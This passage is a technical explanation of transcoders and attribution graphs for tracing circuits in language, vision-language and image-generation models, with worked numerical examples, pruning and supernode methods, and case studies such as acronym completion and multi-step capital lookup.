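Gradient times activation gave the upstream latent a contribution of 2.0, more than the whole preactivation. This is the sum of 1.2 for the direct route and 0.8 for the route through the MLP, although the MLP's output adds only 0.4. The difference comes from the neuron's bias of −1, which cancels half of the neuron's input of 2. The transcoder graph shows this at the transcoder latent, which has an incoming edge of 2.0 from the upstream latent and a bias of −1.

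Single edges are exact, but chains of edges are not linear. Removing the upstream latent removes its direct edge of 1.2. It also lowers the transcoder latent's preactivation from 1 to −1, which switches that latent off and removes another 0.4, for a total of 1.6, the true effect. Multiplying along the chain without checking the threshold would give $1.2 + 2 \cdot 0.4 = 2.0$ again.

### The first transcoder circuits

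Other researchers had already proposed transcoders, under names such as "MLP stretchers", but had not studied them in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and first checked whether they were worse than autoencoders. For one layer of Pythia-410M, they read the texts that most activated 50 random latents of each kind, without knowing which kind each latent was. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents, a difference too small to mean much. Of the latents with a pattern, 16 from the autoencoder and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

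Dunefsky and colleagues also put each transcoder into the model in place of the MLP layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. With the same number of active latents, transcoders did as well as or better than autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. The comparison favours transcoders somewhat, because the learning rate was tuned for them and then also used for the autoencoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that published comparisons of this kind have had conflicting results. The case for transcoders therefore depends mostly on the circuit analysis they make possible.

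To find those circuits, Dunefsky and colleagues start at one latent and work backwards. An earlier latent at the same position contributes $z_i(d_i \cdot e_j)$. An attention head contributes, for each source token $s$,

$$A_{ts}\,\big((W_O W_V)^\top e_j\big) \cdot x_s$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the attention weight observed on the prompt. The vector $(W_O W_V)^\top e_j$ is the direction at token $s$ that the head carries into latent $j$, so the same question can be asked again one step earlier with this vector in place of $e_j$. At each step the algorithm keeps only the largest contributors, then merges the resulting paths into one graph.

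They tested the method by guessing what a latent responds to without seeing any text. For latent 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they took a passage on which it fires strongly and traced its inputs. These included layer-0 latents for semicolons at the same token, years such as 1973 one token earlier, surnames before that, and an opening parenthesis six tokens back. They guessed that latent 355 fires on semicolons in citations, and the passages that activate it most turned out to include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because they guessed before looking, this is better evidence than a circuit labelled by someone who already knew the answer. But they made only nine such attempts, and the evaluation was qualitative.

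A second test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues zeroed all but the top $k$ latents of that layer's transcoder, ranked by how much their activation varied over 100 such prompts, and did the same with the MLP's neurons. When fewer than 24 units were kept, latents preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, apparently because it promotes all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't recover all of the original model's performance, so it misses some of what the MLP does here.

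### Linear computation graphs

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined transcoders for the MLP layers of GPT-2 small with autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs, so that everything that writes to the residual stream has latents. When the attention patterns are held fixed, every edge is linear, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the ReLU inside each node.

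They prove that a node's activation equals the sum of the attributions of all the leaves, the nodes with no incoming edges. A leaf's attribution is its activation times the gradient, taken through every path in the graph. The two-dimensional example shows how this fits with the edges in the table if biases count as leaves. The attributions are then 2.0 for the upstream latent, 0.4 for the rest of the stream, $-1 \cdot 0.4 = -0.4$ for the transcoder latent's bias and −0.5 for the downstream bias, which add up to 1.5. Gradient times activation is therefore a correct term in this sum, but it is misleading without the bias that offsets it.

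Because the sum is exact, it can show contributions that oppose each other. Ge and colleagues studied a latent in layer 1 that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a latent for the opening bracket contributed 104 per cent of the layer 1 latent's activation at the first level of nesting and 314 per cent at the "3". The share can exceed 100 per cent because a latent for closing brackets contributes negatively, and one bracket has already closed by the "3". About 84 per cent of the opening bracket's contribution came through a single attention head.

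They also changed how they select a subgraph. Thresholding can keep a node whose effect runs entirely through nodes it drops, which is the weakness that learned masks are meant to fix. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution, stops the gradient at low-scoring nodes during the backward pass, so earlier nodes get no credit for routes through them. On 20 prompts for the task of naming the recipient, it recovered more of the output than ordinary thresholding at every level of sparsity they tried, although it still scores nodes one at a time.

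### Cross-layer transcoders

A separate transcoder for each layer leaves a lot of repetition in the graph. In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, so a component of fixed length has less and less effect after normalisation. Several layers in a row may strengthen the same direction to keep its information usable, and each layer's transcoder then needs its own latent for it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) merges these chains of latents by using a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

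If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the latents there have activations

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell\big)$$

and the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up what latents from all layers so far write to layer $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

A latent in layer 3 of an 18-layer model thus has one encoder direction and 16 decoder directions. Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together on the loss

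$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of latent $i$'s decoder directions joined into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants chosen by the researcher. The tanh levels off at 1, so once a latent is clearly active, making it more active costs almost nothing extra. The factor for decoder length stops a latent from escaping the penalty by shrinking its activation and lengthening its decoder.

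Anthropic researchers trained such transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP outputs with the transcoders' reconstructions and call the result a replacement model. It runs on any text, but its errors build up from layer to layer because each transcoder layer receives a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have distorted. They therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. This model uses the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on that prompt, and at every layer and token position it adds the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction as a constant.

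That constant appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the transcoder latent had learned the decoder direction $(0, 0.4)$ instead of $(0, 0.5)$. Its edge would be 0.32, and an error node containing $(0, 0.1)$ would supply the remaining 0.08, so the preactivation would still be 1.5.

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model by construction, however poor the transcoder is. Even if the transcoder always returned zero, the error nodes would supply every MLP output. It is more informative to measure how much of the graph runs through latents, and to test by experiment whether the two models still agree when perturbed.

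The graph for a prompt has nodes for the token embeddings, the active latents, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is

$$\text{edge}_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J^{\text{stop}}_{(c_s,\ell)\to(c_t,\ell_t)}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are the source's layer and token position, $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are the target's, and $d_s^\ell$ is the direction the source writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$. The matrix $J^{\text{stop}}$ is the Jacobian of the original model with a stop-gradient on all MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The sum ends before $\ell_t$ because the target reads the stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. If a source in layer 3 and a target in layer 6 share a token position, for example, three decoder directions count. With inner products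 of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 and an activation of 2, and leaving out attention and normalisation, the edge is $2 \cdot 0.6 = 1.2$.

With the nonlinearities frozen, the Jacobian is a sum over paths. At each layer a path either stays in the residual stream, which multiplies by the identity, or goes through an attention head $h$, which multiplies by the observed attention weight and the head's matrices:

$$J^{\text{stop}} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{\text{steps}} \pi, \qquad \pi = I \ \text{ or } \ A^h_{c'c}\,W^h_O W^h_V$$

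Here $c$ and $c'$ are the positions before and after the step, and the expression omits the fixed normalisation factors. A single edge can include several attention steps, as when one head copies a name to the next word and a head in a later layer copies it to the end of the sentence. The sum excludes paths through MLP layers, which appear instead as separate edges into and out of the latents that replace those layers.

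One reverse-mode pass per target, with the stop-gradients in place, sums over all these paths and gives the gradient for every source. Multiplying each gradient by its source's activation gives the target's incoming edges. Because the target's preactivation is linear in the sources, the gradient stays constant as their activations are scaled to zero, so integrated gradients would give the same values. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, about 88 latents are active per token, so a 20-token prompt takes roughly 1,800 passes across all layers. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and compute edges only for the most influential latents. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning before anyone can read it.

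### Fidelity and training cost

The full replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP layer, without error nodes or frozen attention, so it is a demanding test of the transcoder. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, to leave out trivial ones, so the figure is not an agreement rate for ordinary text. The graphs need error nodes because the replacement model gives a different answer on the other half of these prompts.

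The normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7 per cent, even with three times as many latents in total and 235 active per token. Larger transcoders reduced the error in both models.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and three times as much text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Researchers must do this training before they can build the first graph, but only once per model. After that, each new prompt needs only the backward passes.

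The size of any predicted effect depends on the derivative, and a transcoder can match the MLP's output closely without matching its derivative as closely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the Jacobians of six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models with those of the MLP layers they replace. In late layers, the transcoders' alignment with the true Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the model's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Almost all of the transcoders' alignment came from latents that closely copy single neurons. The original neurons may therefore be better units for predicting small changes in those layers, even if they are harder to label.

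### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Everything above also works with an ordinary transcoder for each layer, with one decoder direction per source in the edge formula instead of a sum. Cross-layer transcoders mainly shorten the paths through the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents only, which latents in layer 1 replace in the cross-layer version. In the pair of graphs that Ameisen and colleagues publish to illustrate the difference, the average path from a token to the output has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

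Shorter paths also lose less to errors. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens through latents, rather than starting at an error node. In another published pair of graphs, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones. The completeness score, which measures only how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors, was almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement scores. If a fifth of the influence comes from errors at every step, 60 per cent is left after 2.3 steps and 44 per cent after 3.7.

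But a shorter graph may be less faithful to the model. If the original model really does strengthen "Copenhagen" in seven successive layers, the cross-layer graph has the wrong causal structure. In this example, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. With per-layer transcoders, however, if one latent in a long chain is missing, the path can't be traced past it.

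Cross-layer transcoders also need far more parameters than per-layer transcoders, because the number of decoder directions grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders still do better on some measures, and about equally well on others, when both kinds are trained with the same amount of compute.

Later comparisons found smaller differences. In August 2025, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of parameters. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores for the same number of active latents, though not dramatically higher. The group also tried a substitute that takes less compute, a per-layer transcoder with an added linear connection from input to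 output. It reconstructed the MLP output more accurately but didn't give better replacement scores on GPT-2, possibly because the linear connection passes on errors from earlier layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds the two kinds about equally accurate in an image model. Both worked well when they replaced only late layers, and worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

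The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. Researchers at Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder to revisit how GPT-2 small picks a later year. Lindsey and colleagues report that some of the latents they found are very specific. One fires only if the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Penalising latent activity favours narrow latents, so the model may appear to use many small rules partly because of the transcoder. For the same reason, one prompt's graph is a poor guide to how the model handles all years.

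Cross-layer transcoders are the better starting point for a small model where compute is not a concern, because their graphs are easier to read. Per-layer transcoders are safer for working out which layer does what, since each latent writes only where the original MLP did.

### Open tools

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes these graphs for public models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works with both kinds of transcoder. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and one prompt, whereas Marks and colleagues' procedure requires a dataset and a score. By default the library computes attributions for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer cover 95 per cent of the probability. It can also start from the difference between two logits, such as "are" minus "is". This restores the contrast that Udell's experiments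 lacked, because the contributions of latents that support both answers equally cancel out.

The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them when needed. A graph for Gemma 2 2B then fits on a GPU with 15 GB of memory, which Google Colab offers for free. People who don't write code can use Neuronpedia, a website where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

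As a check, Hanna and colleagues repeated on Gemma 2 2B an experiment done on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced these with latents for California, the top answer changed to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues note that the graph for a similar prompt also has direct paths from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently both works out the answer in two steps and partly remembers it.

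The range of supported models has since grown. The documentation for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. By default, the tool limits a graph to 7,500 latents, because the number of active latents grows with the length of the prompt.

The library does not train transcoders. *CLT-Forge* trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer. Its developers trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Each latent needs a decoder direction for its own layer and every later one, so the transcoder has about 18 billion decoder parameters, compared with about one billion parameters in the model itself. To handle this many parameters, the software divides the latents among the GPUs.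 Once few latents are active, it looks up only their decoder directions instead of multiplying by the full matrix.

Storage is the other obstacle, because training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer for 300 million tokens. Rounding these activations to eight bits and compressing them reduced the stored data from about 20 TB to 4 TB but introduced a 12.5 per cent error. The resulting transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs and reach replacement scores of about 0.8.

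Researchers still train transcoders for low reconstruction error, although they care more about the graph. CLT-Forge reports that optimizing the replacement score directly made training unstable. Lindsey and colleagues tried fine-tuning the transcoders so that the whole replacement model would predict the same next tokens as the original. This brought the predictions closer but didn't improve the replacement scores.

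## Reducing an attribution graph to a readable explanation

Ameisen and colleagues reduce the millions of edges in an attribution graph to a readable diagram in two stages. A program first removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. A person then groups the remaining latents that have similar roles and draws a diagram of the groups.

### Influence along every path

An edge gives only the direct effect of one node on another. A latent with a weak direct edge to the output can still matter a lot if it drives other latents that have strong edges to the output. To measure its importance, we need the combined strength of all paths from it to the output, and there are too many to list.

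Ameisen and colleagues get this sum from one matrix calculation. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If the output has incoming edges of 4 from latent $q$ and 1 from latent $p$, for example, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. These shares form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. $A^2$ therefore contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding up all lengths gives the influence matrix:

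$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after a finite number of terms because edges only run forwards through the model. The output's row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the output. If the graph has several candidate next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

Consider a graph with one token, the latents $p$ and $q$, and one output. Latent $p$ gets all its input from the token. Latent $q$ gets 0.25 from the token and 0.75 from $p$, and the output gets 0.8 from $q$ and 0.2 from $p$. With the nodes in the order token, $p$, $q$, output, the two matrices are

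$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can check the last row of $B$ by hand by adding the strengths of the paths to the output. Latent $q$ has one path, with strength 0.8. Latent $p$ has its direct edge of 0.2 and a path through $q$ of $0.75 \cdot 0.8 = 0.6$, for a total of 0.8. The token has three paths, with strengths of 0.2 through $p$ alone, 0.2 through $q$ alone and 0.6 through both, for a total of 1.0. Latents $p$ and $q$ therefore have equal influence on the output, even though $p$'s direct edge is only a quarter as strong as $q$'s.

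The three influences sum to 2.6 because a path can pass through several nodes, so a node's influence is not its share of the output. Influence is still useful for ranking nodes because, on 20 prompts, it predicted the effect of removing a latent better than the latent's direct edge or activation did.

### Pruning the graph

The pruning procedure applies this calculation twice:

1. Rank the nodes by influence on the output, and keep those at the top that together account for 80 per cent of the total.
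2. Normalise the edges between the remaining nodes again, and recompute the influences.
3. Score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. An output node counts as having influence equal to its probability.
4. Keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98 per cent of the total.

An edge's score is the total strength of the paths that begin with that edge. In the example, with an output probability of 1, the edges from the token to $p$ and from $q$ to the output each score 0.8. The edge from $p$ to $q$ scores 0.6, and the other two score 0.2 each. A threshold of 98 per cent keeps all five edges, while one of 80 per cent would keep only the chain from the token through $p$ and $q$ to the output.

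Ameisen and colleagues chose the default pruning settings by hand and call them arbitrary. These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The influence matrix also provides the replacement and completeness scores that Ameisen and colleagues used to compare transcoders. The replacement score, the share of influence that starts at tokens, comes from the output's row of $B$. The completeness score averages the error-free share of each node's inputs, weighted by the nodes' influence. Suppose that the 0.25 entering $q$ came from an error node instead of the token. The error node's influence on the output would be $0.25 \cdot 0.8 = 0.2$, so the replacement score would be 0.8. The completeness score would be higher, because only $q$ has an error among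 its inputs:

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.75}{1 + 0.8 + 0.8} = 0.92$$

The nodes removed from a pruned graph also count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of an invented organisation.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
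| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers its completeness by 0.17. In the 55-node version, 30 per cent of the weighted input to the nodes comes from errors or from nodes that aren't shown.

An explanation should not depend on a hand-picked threshold. *CIRCUS* (2026) therefore prunes the same graph with many settings and scores each edge by the fraction of settings in which it survives. An edge that appears in 18 of 20 pruned graphs scores 0.9. Looser thresholds mostly add edges to those that stricter ones keep, so the score probably tracks influence closely. The score also covers only the chosen settings and can't reveal an error in the original graph.

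### What absolute values hide

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between supporting an output and opposing it. If the direct edge from $p$ to the output were negative, $p$ would raise the output by 0.6 through $q$ and lower it by 0.2 directly. Its net contribution would be 0.4, but its influence would still be 0.8. A latent can therefore rank near the top of the graph even if its two routes cancel exactly.

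Inputs that cancel cause a similar problem. A latent with inputs of +50 and −49 is barely active, but each source gets about half the credit for it.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. With $p$'s direct edge negative, $q$ would then supply all of the output's input, and $p$'s influence would be 0.75. This removes the false credit but also hides inhibition, so a latent that only suppresses others would have no influence. Absolute values seem the better default for pruning, since a reader can still see the sign of each remaining edge. For example, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", latents related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football", and both help to explain the answer.

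### Supernodes

Many of the latents that survive pruning have nearly the same role. In one acronym prompt, three latents are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode.

Related latents often need to be grouped because the transcoders divide concepts finely. In a test on twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single latent was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents.

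The grouping depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Latents may belong together because they fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. Ideally the members of a group promote each other and affect later nodes with the same sign. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a supernode $S$ to a supernode $T$ as a weighted average of the shares that members of $T$ receive from members of $S$:

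$$\text{edge}(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

The weight $x_t$ is the share of latent $t$'s input that comes from outside $T$. Suppose $T$ has two latents. The first gets all its input from outside $T$, including 0.6 from $S$. The second gets half its input from the first and 0.1 from $S$. The edge is then $(1 \cdot 0.6 + 0.5 \cdot 0.1)/1.5 = 0.43$. A plain average would be 0.35, because it gives the second latent full weight even though it partly repeats the first.

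When researchers group latents by hand, they can read into them the meaning they hope to find. The supernode for Michael Jordan includes a latent that activates more strongly on "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues also leave out latents that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one indicating that the prompt is a maths problem, and they do not measure how much of the output the finished diagram explains. A completeness score of 0.70 therefore applies to the pruned graph, and the diagram drawn from it covers less.

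### Completing an acronym

The 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", which is a single token. The organisation is fictional, so the model has to build the acronym from the words in the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the graph back from "DAG" and found three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word lead to latents that promote its first letter in the right position. Attention heads carry the information from the word to the end of the prompt, where MLP latents amplify it. The "Digital" and "Analytics" paths both feed a supernode for "DA", and all three paths contribute to a supernode for the whole token "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the output, through attention heads alone. Two other supernodes, one for being inside an acronym and one for an N at the start of an acronym, also raise the score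 of "DAG".

To test the diagram, the researchers reversed the activations of one supernode at a time in the original model. Suppressing the supernode for a word weakened the one for its letter, and suppressing the supernode for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the one for "DA", as the graph predicts.

"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The prompt already contains its N, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word also helps determine where attention heads attend. The graph would not show this because it treats attention patterns as fixed. The diagram therefore shows how the letters reach the output, but not how the model selects the three words whose first letters are still missing.

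### From Dallas to Austin

The acronym prompt contains all the information needed for the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a prompt that leaves out a necessary piece, the fact that the state is Texas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Hanna and colleagues repeated this experiment on Gemma 2 2B.

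In the two-step route of Haiku's graph, latents for "Dallas" activate latents for Texas, which promote a supernode for saying "Austin". Latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also feed the "Austin" supernode. The answer depends on both paths. The graph also contains a shortcut that connects Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

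Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions, which guards against adjusting the diagram to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents. The model then named the capitals of other states. When the "say a capital" latents were suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

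They then ran the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with California latents in the middle. Swapping these in for the Texas latents made Haiku answer "Sacramento", as Gemma later did. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, but it does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. The case is also favourable, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from that quarter.

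### Automating the grouping

Annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, instead. The model first describes each latent, using five texts that activate the latent and the words the latent promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential latents into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges duplicate supernodes and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one with about 585.

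Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick out the one latent in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded for 67 per cent of the human supernodes and 81 per cent of automatic ones of similar size. In another test, it had to find the texts that activate a supernode, and it scored 82 per cent for both kinds.

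These scores favour groups of latents with similar descriptions. A good supernode, however, may contain latents with different descriptions but the same role on the prompt. The pipeline cannot detect that shared role because it ignores the graph's edges and the latents' layers and token positions. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

The pipeline works well when the intermediate concept has a name. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activations raised it. The Dallas result is therefore typical, at least for questions about capitals.

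Other methods group latents by what they do. ADAG, which Patel and colleagues also used, clusters neurons by their attribution profiles. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) runs each latent on a set of related prompts and records how its activation changes. Fixed rules then assign it one of four roles, and latents with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace each assignment to the threshold that produced it, which is harder when a language model makes the assignments. The paper also tests supernodes by swapping them between prompts and comparing the effect with that of matched random latents.

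When annotating graphs takes little work, researchers can also search for behaviour nobody has thought to test. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate them, and read the top ten themselves. Only two were interesting, but finding them took little reading. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River latents are active although the prompt never mentions water, and the model then continues with "of the Flathead River".

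### Planning in models of different sizes

The river example suggests that a model can prepare for words several tokens ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also changes the words before it so that they fit. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it.

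The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between. In the 14B model's graph, latents for accountants activate latents that promote the word "accountant", and these activate others that promote "an".

Hanna and Ameisen used the influence calculation to measure how much of the flow from prompt to output passes through the planning latents. When the answer was "an", more of the flow passed through these latents on prompts the model got right. The share was small even then, probably because much of the graph deals with the need for an article of either kind. Setting the planning latents to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", which the models would choose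 anyway.

The accountant planning latents promote "an" largely through the intermediate latents in the graph, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other latents and repeated the interventions, the effects were much weaker. The 4B and 8B models have the same mechanism, but it works less reliably. On the "an" prompts these models got wrong, far fewer of their planning latents were active.

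The graphs for Qwen-3 show little planning over longer distances. Some latents track the rhyme and the end of the line, but even the large models seldom used a planned rhyme to shape the words leading up to it. In contrast, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet, latents for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The difference may be partly due to the tools. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined and could not rule out that their transcoder had missed planned words in the rest.

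Graphs can also isolate what later training adds to a model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains small transcoders on the changes that reasoning training makes to a model's MLP layers, and leaves the base model's computation in the paths between them. In the case study, the model interrupts its reasoning with "Wait", and the largest contributions come from adapter latents that promote such words. Earlier uses of these words in the text also contribute, which suggests that the model is partly repeating itself.

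### Images

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois extended the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, a model that reads images as well as text. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 layers. The model turns an image into 256 tokens, and a latent that fires on one of these is hard to label because the token is not a word. Yang and colleagues therefore made heat maps of the parts of the image that the vision encoder attends to, and grouped the latents by hand.

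Latents that combine a visual pattern with its meaning appeared only in the higher layers. Latents for things that look alike tended to fire together, so the language part of the model seems to keep some information about appearance. The case studies include visual arithmetic, an association between Mars and a space shuttle, and a hallucination about a hand with six fingers. Yang and colleagues tested their circuits by changing latents and judging the new outputs by eye. They ran these tests on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the results show that the circuits control that version but are weaker evidence about Gemma itself.

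Image generators start from noise and remove it in steps. They have no next token, so their graphs need a different target. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an open image generator that uses separate streams of tokens for the prompt and the image. Each graph explains why one latent fires at one position and one step. Even so, a graph has about 10,000 nodes when its target is in the image stream, and computing it takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100.

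Mazur and colleagues merge the copies of a latent at different positions, which leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes. Opposite effects at different positions can then cancel. Pruning with the same thresholds of 80 and 98 per cent removes much less than in language models, reducing the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and edges by a factor of 10.

In the graphs, the model relies on the prompt in early steps and increasingly on the image itself in later ones. Researchers already knew of this shift, so it is mainly a check on the method. A more useful result concerns colour priors, the tendency to draw an object in its usual colour whatever the prompt asks for. Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing latents to change, with the same budget for each. Changing latents from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target latent alone, and ruined the object less often than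 changing latents chosen because they fire together with the target.

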